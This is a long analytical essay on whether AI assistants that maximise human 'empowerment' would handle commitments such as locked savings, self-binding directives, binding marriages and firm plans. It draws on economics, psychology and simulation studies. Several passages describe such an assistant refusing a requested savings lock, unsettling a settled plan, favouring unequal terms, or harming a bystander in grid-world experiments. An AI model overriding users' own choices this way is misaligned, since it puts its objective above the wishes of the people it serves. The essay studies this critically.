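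The team had to choose the threshold by hand, as with c in the lander study. They set it at about 80% in the simulations but about 6% in the human study, because people in a small pilot study tended to prefer the assistant with the lower threshold. A poor choice makes suggestions too long or too short, but a programmer can reject them with a keystroke.

### What remains untested

In several other experiments, completing a task leaves the user's options intact, so the assistant has no reason to delay it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses small grid worlds in which a simulated user receives a new goal as soon as they reach the old one. The cooking game in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* likewise continues after each dish. These designs still suit the papers' research questions, such as whether helping one person harms another. In the grid worlds it often did,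 as the assistant reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions.

The most recent work is theoretical. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer controls that affect many irrelevant things to controls that would let the person reach every goal they might have. For example, ten switches for ten lamps that nobody cares about provide 10 bits of empowerment, while a menu of the four things a person might want provides 2. They also simulated random single-step environments, where empowerment was correlated with two measures that take account of goals but agreed with them on the best state only about half the time. The simulations involved no human participants, and because they lasted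 only one step, they could not show a choice closing off later options.

No published experiment appears to have tested an empowering assistant on a real person's binding choice, such as a marriage, a house purchase or a decision to lock money away. The lander study comes closest, because a landing can't be undone within the round and the copilot could prevent it. But a player whose copilot hovers loses only that round and starts another, and no player had a reason to want to give up options permanently. A closer test could give an assistant control over part of a participant's payment and let the participant ask it to lock that money away until a later date. Researchers could vary how much weight the assistant gave to empowerment and record whether it carried out the request, delayed it or argued against it.

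## Why do people restrict their own future choices?

The simplest theory of choice can't explain why someone would ask a bank to lock away their savings. In that theory, people always pick the best option available, so a set of options is worth exactly as much as the best one in it. An extra option can't do any harm, because people can ignore it, so removing one never helps.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, examined a looser version of this idea. Kreps considered people who choose a set of options now and one item from it later, and who think a set is at least as good as any smaller set it contains. They may also prefer two sets combined to either one alone. For example, a traveller who doesn't know whether it will rain prefers a suitcase with both a coat and sandals to one with only a coat or only sandals. This explains why people keep options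 open, but it doesn't explain why they would want to remove one.

Some people restrict their future choices so that others can rely on them. But someone who locks away their savings may have nobody else in mind, and the main explanations for this involve a conflict within the person.

### Plans that people later abandon

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that people who are free to reconsider a plan generally won't stick to it, even if nothing unexpected happens. They will if they discount the future at a constant rate, because the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is then the same in 1956 as it is in 1957. If the rate depends on how far away something is, the relative importance of the two years changes as they get closer.

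Present bias is the best-known pattern of this kind. Economists usually write it as

value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is the satisfaction a person gets now, u₁ is what they get one period later, and so on. The factor δ is an ordinary discount factor, like the γ in effective empowerment. The factor β, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, illustrates it with β = ½ and δ = 1, so that everything later than now has half weight, however much later it is.

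Suppose doing the household accounts on Saturday causes a person 6 units of discomfort and brings 10 units of relief on Sunday. With Laibson's values, the task looks worthwhile on Friday but not on Saturday.

| Day of the decision | Saturday's cost | Sunday's benefit | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | −3 | +5 | +2 | Do the accounts tomorrow |
| Saturday | −6 | +5 | −1 | Don't do them |

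Impatience alone does not cause the reversal. Someone who halves the weight of an outcome for each day of delay values the task at −0.5 on Friday and −1 on Saturday. Both values are negative, so that person never plans to do the accounts and has no plan to abandon.

Laibson describes several experiments in which people's choices reversed in this way. In one, 74% of people chose fruit over chocolate when deciding what to eat the following week, but 70% chose chocolate when they would eat it immediately. In another, people picked from 24 films, and 66% chose a lowbrow one for that evening, but only 29% chose one for two weeks later.

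According to Strotz, people who expect to abandon their plans can either choose the best plan among those they will follow, or precommit by making the alternative impossible or arranging a penalty for it. In the example, a fine of 2 units for skipping the accounts would be enough, because on Saturday a loss of 1 is better than a loss of 2. The person does the accounts, avoids the fine, and gets the result they wanted on Friday. Strotz's paper opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go.

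Ordinary inconvenience can have the same effect. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson modelled a consumer whose asset takes one period to sell, so the consumer cannot spend the proceeds on impulse. The model suggests that financial innovation may have lowered saving in the United States by making assets easier to sell. An empowering assistant would have reason to make assets easier to sell too, since faster access to money gives people more options at short notice.

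### Temptations that people resist

In Strotz's theory, a tempting option does harm because people choose it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, showed how an option can do harm even when people don't choose it. Their example is a person who wants a vegetarian lunch but knows they will crave a hamburger at midday. The person can order the vegetarian dish anyway, but resisting the hamburger takes effort, so they would prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers.

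The theory gives each meal two scores. The score u measures how good the meal is when there is no alternative, and v measures how tempting it is. A menu A then has the value

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

The person chooses the meal with the highest combined score, u + v, but self-control lowers the menu's value by the gap in v between the most tempting meal and the one they choose. Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. If only the vegetarian dish is available, the menu is worth 10. If both are available, the person still chooses the vegetarian dish, because its combined score is 10 and the hamburger's is 7, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7. Removing the hamburger therefore makes the person better off by 3, even though they would not have eaten it.

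If the hamburger's v rises to 8, its combined score is 12 and the person gives in. The menu is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

The theories differ on whether removing an option makes a person better off. For Strotz, the person's preferences on Friday and Saturday conflict, so a lock that satisfies one set frustrates the other. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that preferences stay the same, so the diner is unambiguously better off without the hamburger. For people who always give in, the two theories predict the same behaviour, so an assistant could not tell which was right by watching them.

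An empowering assistant would also misjudge the diner who resists the hamburger. It gave the house buyer the highest score when the buyer could still make the purchase but never did. For the diner, having the hamburger on the menu and resisting it is worth 3 less than having a menu without it.

### Locked savings accounts

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people would restrict themselves if they got nothing else in return. Working with a rural bank in the Philippines, they surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and then offered a new account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients who opened one chose a date or a savings target and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. They could not change the rule later, though the bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account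 paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary one.

Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 opened one. Most of them also paid a small fee for a locked money box that only the bank could open. After 12 months, average savings among everyone who received the offer, including those who declined it, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group. This difference was 81% of clients' average savings before the experiment. Part of the effect may have come from naming a goal for the money instead of from the lock.

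The survey had included hypothetical choices between money sooner and more money later. Women whose answers showed present bias were significantly more likely to open the account. The pattern for men was similar but could have been due to chance. Clients who opened an account ruled out many small purchases so that they could make a large one. Nearly half were saving for a celebration, such as Christmas or a birthday, and a fifth for education.

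Later evidence is less encouraging. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports an experiment with 913 people on low incomes, also in the Philippines. John offered half of them an account that required regular deposits. Clients chose their own penalty for missing deposits, and the money went to charity. A quarter could open a locked account like the one in the earlier trial, and the rest formed the control group.

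| | Account with regular deposits | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who accepted | 27% | 42% |
| Average extra savings compared with the control group | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Share of clients who failed to follow through | 55% broke the savings plan | 79% made no deposit after the first |

The average gain from regular deposits was large, but the 55% who broke their plans paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of them stopped depositing straight after opening the account, so they had saved hardly anything. Most of the others completed their plans. John argues that bad luck would not produce such a sharp split, and that many clients probably chose penalties too small to change their behaviour.

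In the accounts example, a person with a β of 0.5 needs a penalty of at least 1 unit to do the accounts on Saturday. If they believe their β is 0.55, they calculate that a penalty of 0.5 units will be enough. On Saturday the task still looks like a loss of 1 unit, so they skip it and pay the penalty, which leaves them worse off than if they had never made the commitment. Someone who knew their own β would have set a large enough penalty, and someone who expected no problem would have set none, so the people most at risk are those who know they have a problem but underestimate it. In John's data, people who showed more awareness of their own present bias were less likely to open the account, chose higher penalties if they did, and broke their plans less often.

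John found low follow-through in other studies too. In the trial by Ashraf and colleagues, only 6 of the 62 clients who had to reach a chosen amount did so within a year. In another trial, smokers could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. The offer raised the quitting rate by 3 percentage points, but 66% of those who signed up failed the test. By contrast, data-entry workers could choose a contract that halved their pay on days when they missed a target, and those who chose it met the target 97.4% of the time, probably because the penalty was large and they set cautious targets. Failing to complete a plan doesn't prove that the commitment did harm, since people may benefit from trying.

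Many people don't want commitment devices, especially if they have to pay for them. In one experiment that Laibson reports, 48 of 80 people agreed to bind themselves to a work schedule, but they were generally unwilling to pay for it. Laibson points out that few companies sell pure commitment devices, although schools and employers impose deadlines and attendance rules that work the same way. One explanation is that people overestimate their future self-control, so they see no need for help. Laibson once bought a $3,000 treadmill, used it fewer than ten times and gave it away.

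### Agreeing in advance to psychiatric treatment

Some people with severe mental illness want to make a much more serious commitment. In a self-binding directive, a person who is currently well consents to compulsory hospital admission or treatment in a future crisis. They can't revoke it during such a crisis, as *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

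The best evidence on whether patients want self-binding directives comes from a British survey of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, an illness in which severe episodes alternate with periods of good health. Of those surveyed, 77% thought the directives were a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against them (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*).

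The researchers also analysed written explanations from 565 of these people. Among those in favour, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. Among the 65 who were against, 40% said their thinking when unwell was still valid, and about half had practical worries about writing the directives or putting them into effect. The first report on the survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment and people who trusted mental health services.

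The 77% figure probably overstates support among patients generally. The survey went to a charity's mailing list, and only 5.6% of those on it completed a questionnaire. The question opened with the statement that some people consider a self-binding statement a good idea. It was also about advance care plans in general, with no mention of compulsory treatment. Still, more than a third of the supporters who explained their views had been detained under mental health law, so many of them knew what they might be agreeing to.

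### How empowerment scores a lock

A lock that only removes actions, such as the smoker's safe, can't raise empowerment, because the person could already choose not to take those actions. Empowerment, which is measured in bits, therefore reflects what Kreps called a preference for flexibility, in which having more options is never worse.

Suppose a saver could spend some money on any of four small things this week, or keep it and buy any of eight larger things in December. Without a lock on the account, the saver has 12 possible futures, or 3.58 bits of empowerment. If the bank locks the account until December, eight remain, or 3 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to refuse if the saver asks for the lock, because it would lose 0.58 bits. But if this saver always spends the money by Friday, the eight larger purchases will never happen without the lock. They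 are included in the 12 because someone with perfect self-control could make them.

In an online discussion, a commenter pointed out to Cannell that people often accept restrictions for safety, such as fences at the top of stairs and limits on the sale of dangerous drugs. Cannell replied that these restrictions increase empowerment in the long run. Death and disability remove nearly all of a person's options, and addiction removes many of them. Someone who bars themselves from an addictive drug may therefore end up with more options.

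This plausibly describes what happens to people, but it does not follow from the formula. Suppose a person who stays off a drug has eight possible futures and an addicted person has two different ones. Before the person decides, all ten are within reach, so empowerment is 3.32 bits, and barring the drug reduces it to 3. Barring the drug helps only if the assistant predicts that the person may take it. If the probability of that is q, expected empowerment after the decision is 3 − 2q bits without the bar and 3 bits with it. At q = 30%, the bar adds 0.6 bits.

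The other commenter made a similar objection, that the assistant would need a model of human irrationality, and that building one is most of the difficulty of making AI serve people's interests. Cannell disagreed and gave the example of a child who doesn't understand what a stair fence is for. In Cannell's view, the AI should calculate the child's empowerment using its own, better knowledge of the world, which includes the danger of falling. But a child who made the best possible use of every action would stay away from the stairs. Unless the child might fall by pure accident, the assistant needs to predict what the child will do, as well as know that the stairs are dangerous.

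In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell accepts part of this point. Some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation counts that money as already ours. Cannell therefore wants the calculation to use a realistic model of what an agent can do, which would exclude keystrokes nobody could work out. To justify barring the drug, the model would also have to exclude things that people could easily do but won't, such as leaving the drug alone.

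Even with a perfect prediction, an assistant that locks up the drug because of the formula 3 − 2q has an equally strong reason to lock up the deposit for the house. The same formula applies to the house purchase, because the buyer also went from eight futures to two.

### Does effective empowerment account for weakness of will?

Effective empowerment uses a person's actual behaviour, so it doesn't assume perfect self-control. It also adds up influence over time, so it can favour a lock that protects later choices. Suppose the saver either spends the money this week or keeps it until December, when there are four equally likely ways to use it. The December choice carries 2 bits, and discounting gives it a weight of 0.8. The results depend on how predictable the saver is.

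| Saver | Without a lock | With a lock |
|---|---|---|
| Always spends the money this week, but would have four equally likely uses for it in December | 0 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Spends it this week half the time, with the same four uses in December | 1.8 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Always spends it this week, but wants it only for school fees in December | 0 bits | 0 bits |

For the first saver, the lock scores higher on the measure. The second saver loses the money half the time and may want a lock just as much, but the assistant has a reason to refuse it because the measure counts this week's unpredictable choice as influence. The third saver has the clearest goal but gains nothing on the measure, because a predictable payment carries no information. Many real savers may be like the third, since the bank in the first Philippine trial encouraged every client to write down what the money was for.

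*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a link between effective empowerment and reward, but the proof doesn't cover these people either. It assumes that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, and the person with the accounts to do chooses the worse action every Saturday, judged by the standard they held on Friday.

A record of behaviour also doesn't show which choices people regret. Two people who spend all their wages every week look the same to the assistant, although one enjoys living that way and the other keeps failing to save. If the second person asked for a lock, that would distinguish them, but effective empowerment treats the request as just another action, regardless of what it reveals about the person's wishes.

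The assistant would also have to predict how someone will behave under a lock on their choices that they have never used, using only records of what they did without one. People may have the same difficulty predicting their own behaviour. John suggests that they can learn from experience that they don't save on their own, and still not know what they will do once they face a penalty.

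## What do marriages, promises and plans lose if they stay reversible?

Two people with perfect self-control might still want a marriage that is hard to leave. Present bias can't explain this, because neither has to guard against a change of heart that they would later regret. One explanation is that people cooperate less with someone who can walk away. Others are that people can't build on a decision they keep reopening, and that the option of leaving changes what it is like to stay.

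### Promises that others can rely on

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options, because doing so changes what others do. One of his examples is the right to be sued. A company that no one can sue will struggle to borrow, because lenders can't make it keep its promise to repay.

The same reasoning applies to marriage. Suppose one spouse could train as a doctor if the other supported them both for several years. The supporter gives up 10 units now, and the training produces 30 units later, which the couple will share equally if they are still together. The supporter gains only if the chance of staying together is above two thirds. If it is 60%, the supporter expects to get back 9 of the 10 units and refuses, so the couple loses a net gain of 20. A promise to stay doesn't change this if the spouse who made it can break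 it without losing anything.

The argument depends on three premises: some valuable joint projects require one person to contribute first, that person will do so only if they expect the other to stay, and a binding commitment makes staying more likely. The argument holds even if neither person is weak-willed, since the newly qualified doctor might leave after careful thought.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that the power to make binding promises is an integral part of treating someone well in a close relationship between equals. A friend who says "I'll come to the hospital with you unless I change my mind" has predicted their own behaviour, and the other person still can't count on them.

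### What happened when divorce became easier

Changes in American divorce law provide a partial test. Most states once granted a divorce only if both spouses agreed or one proved wrongdoing by the other. Between 1967 and 1978, 29 states began to allow unilateral divorce, in which either spouse can end the marriage on demand. Couples could already divorce by agreement, so the reform mainly allowed one spouse to leave without the other's consent.

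Stevenson (2006), in *The Impact of Divorce Laws on Marriage-Specific Capital*, used the 1970 and 1980 censuses to compare newlyweds in states that changed their divorce laws with newlyweds in states that didn't. The study measured investments that are worth more inside a marriage than outside it.

| Newlywed couples | Effect of unilateral divorce |
|---|---|
| One spouse supports the other through education | About 10% less likely |
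| The couple has a child | 6% to 8% less likely, depending on the statistical controls |
| Both spouses work full-time | 8% more likely |
| The wife has a job | 5% more likely |
| The couple owns a home | No overall effect |

Both spouses working full time counts as lower investment here because a spouse who specialises in running the household depends on the marriage lasting. Stevenson points out that couples could have responded by investing more instead, so that they would lose more by leaving. The fall in births suggests this was not the main response.

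Stevenson studied only couples in their first two years of marriage because easier divorce leaves fewer unhappy couples among the longer-married, which would distort the comparison. But this method can't separate changes in how couples behaved from changes in who married. A newer analysis, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of Divorce Laws on the Equilibrium in the Marriage Market* (2024), found that unilateral divorce made people more likely to marry someone similar to themselves. In its model, this happens largely because spouses share less risk and cooperate less, which also fits Schelling's argument.

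The employment figures are weaker evidence than the education figure. *Divorce Law and Women's Labor Supply* (Stevenson, 2008) found that unmarried women also became more likely to work or look for work. They may have expected less security from a future marriage, but something other than divorce law may have changed in those states.

A more serious objection is that a commitment that protects one spouse can trap the other. Stevenson's earlier paper cites her research with Justin Wolfers showing that domestic violence and suicide among women fell after states introduced unilateral divorce. They attribute this to the power to leave, which gave women in the worst marriages more bargaining power. The credibility argument therefore supports letting couples choose a binding marriage, but it doesn't show that the law should make every marriage hard to leave.

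### How an assistant would score a marriage

Suppose a married person can stay married in either of two cities or leave and live alone in either of them. That makes four possible futures, or 2 bits of empowerment. If the marriage becomes binding, only the two married futures remain, or 1 bit. But the partner might then agree to plans they would otherwise refuse, such as paying for a degree or starting a business together. If the person could then choose among eight futures within the marriage, empowerment would rise to 3 bits.

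An assistant would count this gain only if it modelled how the partner responds to a binding marriage. If it assumed the partner would behave the same way whether or not the marriage was binding, it would count two futures lost and none gained.

Even with a good model of the partner, the user's score leaves out part of the benefit. If the partner alone decides whether to start the business, the user can't influence that decision, so it adds nothing to the score, however much the user hopes the partner will go ahead.

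An assistant that serves one spouse also has a reason to prefer unequal terms. Suppose the couple can only stay together or separate, and the user can try for either outcome. If the partner will leave half the time whatever the user does, the user's empowerment is about 0.32 bits, because choosing to stay doesn't reliably keep the couple together.

| Who can leave | User's empowerment |
|---|---|
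| Both spouses | 0.32 bits |
| Only the user | 1 bit |
| Neither spouse | 0 bits |

The score is highest when the partner is bound by the marriage and the user is free to leave it. Few people would knowingly accept such a marriage, so an assistant that predicted the partner would refuse might not propose it. But if the assistant could impose the terms, its objective would give it no reason to avoid doing so.

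### When only the user's empowerment counts

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* shows how this can happen in a much simpler setting. Each simulated world is a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps and another to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither objective included the bystander.

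They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment under the trained assistant with its level when the assistant acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts and shows the share in which the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
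| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the top two rows could easily be due to chance. In the other two rows, the empowering assistant did less damage, but it still harmed the bystander in more than a quarter of the layouts. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the round. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant left the box in place because the user's goals never appeared there, so it gained nothing by freeing the bystander.

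The researchers suggest that the empowering assistant seldom froze the bystander because it assumed the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for interference and had little reason to prevent it. That assumption would be a serious fault in an assistant that advised on marriage, because somebody who moves at random doesn't respond to a promise. The bystanders in the experiment followed a route-planning program, but they didn't adapt to the assistant either. The study therefore can't show what two people gain by binding themselves to each other, though it does show what can happen to a person whom the objective leaves out.

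The researchers also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. Across 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, this joint objective raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. In a marriage, a joint objective would remove the reason to bind only one spouse. Each spouse's lost option to leave would still lower the total, so the couple's new joint options would have to outweigh both losses.

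### Plans that stay settled

People also make commitments that involve nobody else. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention, unlike a strong desire, settles a question. Someone who would like to move to Lisbon may still be comparing it with other cities, but once they intend to move, they stop comparing and start working out when to give up the flat and which language class to take.

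Bratman argues that people make rough plans and fill in the details as they go because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. This works only if they don't readily reconsider their plans, because each later step depends on the earlier ones.

Suppose a training course lasts ten terms and is useless unless completed. Before each term, the student reconsiders, and there is a 10% chance that another career looks slightly better. A student who switches whenever this happens has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of finishing. Each switch may be sensible given what the student knows at the time, but a student who keeps switching may never qualify for anything.

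Reversible decisions also seem to take up attention. The psychology paper *Keeping one's options open* (2011) reports that thoughts related to a decision came to mind more readily while people could still change it. In a second experiment, people who had made a reversible decision had less working memory available, so they could hold less information in mind at once. They also felt more regret, which the researchers attributed partly to their reduced working memory.

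The main objection is that planning requires stability, which is a weaker condition than irreversibility. Bratman thought people should reconsider an intention when circumstances change enough. The philosopher Gary Chartier, in a passage quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines a commitment as a choice someone treats "as not to be simply altered at will". Someone can treat the move to Lisbon that way and still be able to come back. If people can keep to their plans unaided, they get most of the benefits Bratman describes without giving up any options.

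Under the older measure of empowerment, an assistant has no reason to object to a plan like this. The person could still do something else, so the score stays the same. But the assistant also gives the plan no credit, because it already assumes the person could follow any sequence of actions to the end. It starts to resist when the plan requires a step that closes off options, such as selling the house to move.

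An assistant that maximises effective empowerment has a reason to unsettle the plan itself, because a firm decision scores 0 bits, as it did for the determined house buyer. Suppose the assistant kept suggesting other careers until the person chose afresh each year among four equally likely ones, each leading to a different future. Each year's score would then be 2 bits instead of 0.

### Can an unused option be a burden?

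Bratman's argument is about what people can achieve by leaving a question closed. In *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin challenged the assumption that more choices are always better (Pomona College, *Dworkin on Choice*).

An unused option can do harm by tempting people, as with the diner's hamburger, but Dworkin also described other harms. Choosing takes time and effort, and it makes people responsible for things that would otherwise have been outside their control. Suppose a married person could leave on any day without penalty. Staying would then be a fresh decision each day, and a spouse who fell seriously ill might feel a need to justify their partner's staying. A couple could want to avoid that daily decision even if neither of them wanted to leave.

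Experiments don't show that extra options are generally a burden. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments on whether people do worse when they have more to choose from, and the average effect was close to zero. But most of this research concerns shopping, so it has little bearing on marriage. People also change, which is a good reason to keep important options open. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found that people generally underestimate how much they will change.

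Empowerment can't represent the burden that Dworkin describes, because an extra option never lowers the empowerment score unless somebody else reacts to it. An assistant that maximises this score would have no reason to remove the daily option of leaving the marriage, even if both spouses asked it to.

Cheshire Calhoun, whose article *What Good Is Commitment?* was published in 2009, is more sceptical about commitment. According to *Review of Doing Valuable Time by Cheshire Calhoun* (Kauppinen, 2019), Calhoun argues in a later book that a meaningful life is one in which people spend their time on things they judge worth doing for their own sake. A lifelong commitment may give a life a clear theme, but it can also fill it with chores that serve the commitment. Someone devoted to a great cause might spend years raising money, while someone with more modest projects might spend most days doing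 what they value. Calhoun concludes that long-term commitments are optional and that ordinary intentions and provisional plans can be enough.

Kauppinen objects that Calhoun relies too much on people's own judgement of what is worthwhile. By that standard, someone who spent every day listening to podcasts they valued might have a more meaningful life than Nelson Mandela. If meaning depends instead on achieving something of real value, long commitments matter more because many such achievements take decades, though this doesn't show that everyone needs one.

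Calhoun thinks people can live well with or without binding commitments, so the choice is theirs. An assistant that counts options might seem to agree, but it has a reason to steer people away from any commitment that lowers its score.

### Do people prefer what they cannot exchange?

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested whether being able to reverse a choice makes people less satisfied with it. They taught Harvard students to develop photographs and had each one print two favourites, then give one away. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days, and the others had to make a final choice.

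A few days later, students who had made a final choice had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other one, than students who could still swap. The researchers excluded the only student who had asked to swap from the analysis. Another group, asked to predict how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

The students in that experiment knew beforehand whether their choice was final, so those without a second chance may simply have chosen more carefully. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The students learned only afterwards whether they could exchange their poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, those who couldn't exchange it ranked it higher than before, but the others did not.

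The researchers then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About 66% chose the version that allowed exchanges, although it had left people less satisfied.

An empowering assistant would make the same choice as that majority. Two possible posters give a person 1 bit of empowerment and a final choice gives 0, so the assistant would keep the exchange open for everyone, including the third of students who preferred a final choice.

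The two main comparisons were small, with 25 students in the photography experiment and 29 in the poster experiment, and both results only just reached statistical significance. Later work is consistent with them. Three studies in *Reversible decisions* (2013) found that after a final choice, people more easily thought of the chosen item's good points and the rejected item's bad points. After a reversible choice, the opposite tended to happen. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016) describes the evidence for lower satisfaction as unequivocal, but there was little of it. Three years earlier, *Having second thoughts* (2013), a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, had counted very few studies.

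It is also unclear how far the finding applies to marriage. Gilbert and Ebert mention that marital satisfaction in the United States had fallen for 25 years as divorce became more acceptable, even though divorce removes many unhappy couples from the average. They cite the suggestion that being able to leave had made marriage less satisfying, but much else changed in those years.

Greater satisfaction doesn't prove that a binding choice was wise, either. People may learn to put up with a bad marriage, just as they may learn to like a poster they can't return. Gilbert and Ebert say that being able to change one's mind can be valuable when people know little about an option and could make a terrible mistake, as when choosing a home, a job or a marriage partner.

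## Does looking further ahead resolve the conflict?

An assistant that counts a person's options one year from now scores a house purchase as a loss, because the savings are gone and the house has brought in little so far. After ten years, the owner may have paid off much of the loan and be able to sell the house, rent it out or borrow against it. Many commitments reduce a person's options at first and restore them later, so a designer whose assistant resists such commitments might have it look further ahead.

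### The assistant that blocked a tunnel

The main experimental evidence for looking further ahead comes from a maze. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques trained an assistant to maximise the choices open to another simulated agent, the leader. One way to measure those choices is to count the states the leader can reach in n steps. If each action always leads to the same outcome from a given state, this count ranks situations in the same order as empowerment does. The leader could earn a reward at the end of a tunnel, but the assistant had no information about rewards.

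The team tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7, with ten runs per setting. When the horizon was short and the discount factor high, the assistant blocked the tunnel and kept the leader away from the reward. With a horizon of 12 steps, it moved aside.

This happens because the assistant's score depends on how many squares the leader can reach within the horizon. Suppose the leader can move in four directions or stay put. It can reach five squares in one step from the middle of a room, but only two from the closed end of a narrow tunnel. An assistant with a one-step horizon therefore gains 1.32 bits (log₂ 5 − log₂ 2) by keeping the leader in the room. In a maze this small, a 12-step horizon amounts to unlimited look-ahead, so the leader can get from the end of the tunnel to any other square. Being in the tunnel no longer lowers the score, but blocking the tunnel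 still does, because the leader can't reach the squares inside.

The longer horizon resolved the conflict because the leader could walk back out of the tunnel. Suppose a one-way door shuts behind the leader, in a maze with 28 squares outside the tunnel and four inside. Over a long horizon, a leader who stays outside has log₂ 28, or 4.81 bits, of empowerment, and a leader who goes in has 2 bits. The assistant therefore gains 2.81 bits by blocking the tunnel, more than twice as much as with the one-step horizon. Looking further ahead can remove an assistant's resistance to choices that people can undo, but it can also strengthen resistance to irreversible ones.

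The effect of looking further ahead also depends on how the designer measures options. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the variance proxy from the lunar lander study in the same maze and found the opposite pattern. The assistant left the tunnel clear at horizons of one and two steps and blocked it at every longer horizon up to 12. This is probably because the proxy simulates random movements. A leader moving at random seldom finds its way out of a tunnel, so extra steps spread out its possible end positions much less there than in an open room.

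Looking ahead clearly helps when the assistance takes time. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares an assistant with a discount factor of 0.9 to a greedy version that always takes the most empowering action at that moment, and the greedy version did far worse. For instance, an assistant may have to move one box to reach another before the person gains anything. That is a reason for the assistant to plan its own work, but the person in such a task doesn't have to give anything up.

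### Landing before the fuel runs out

In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that a longer horizon would also have stopped the copilot from hovering, because hovering maximises only short-term empowerment. A real lander has limited fuel, its pilot dies if it crashes, and a pilot who lands safely may live for years on the mission. Over years, landing is therefore the most empowering plan.

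Cannell's reply changes the model as well as looking further ahead. In the game, the round ends at touchdown, so a copilot that looked further ahead would find no options after landing. Cannell is right that the copilot would have a reason to land if the world continued afterwards.

But the copilot would have no reason to land soon. Suppose the fuel lasts 20 minutes, a safe descent takes two, and the copilot counts the pilot's options a year from now. A pilot who hovers for 18 minutes and then lands can have the same options a year later as one who lands at once, and can still choose between landing sites while hovering. So the copilot would hover until the last safe moment, unless it also allowed for the risk of engine failure. Someone thinking of buying a house often has no similar deadline to end the waiting.

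### Offers that expire and offers that stay open

The house buyer started with eight possible futures, one of which was buying the house. Suppose that for three years after the purchase, the loan leaves the buyer only two futures, living in the house or renting it out. After that, the buyer can also sell at a profit or borrow to start a business, and can reach 16 futures in all. Without the purchase, the other seven futures stay open the whole time.

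| Horizon | Buy now | Turn down an offer that expires | Wait a year while the offer stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 bit (2 futures) | 2.81 bits (7 futures) | 3.17 bits (9 futures) |
| 4 years | 4 bits (16 futures) | 2.81 bits (7 futures) | 3.17 bits (9 futures) |
| 5 years | 4 bits (16 futures) | 2.81 bits (7 futures) | 4.52 bits (23 futures) |

If the offer is about to expire, a longer horizon resolves the conflict. The assistant resists the purchase at horizons of up to three years and supports it at four years or more.

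Looking further ahead resolves the conflict only if the assistant has a fairly confident forecast. If the 16 futures open up with probability p, and the person otherwise still has only two, the purchase is worth 1 + 3p bits on average. That is more than 2.81 only if p is above about 60%. The seven futures available without the purchase must also not multiply in the meantime. If the person's savings would have grown enough to offer more than 16 futures by the fourth year, the assistant would resist the purchase at every horizon.

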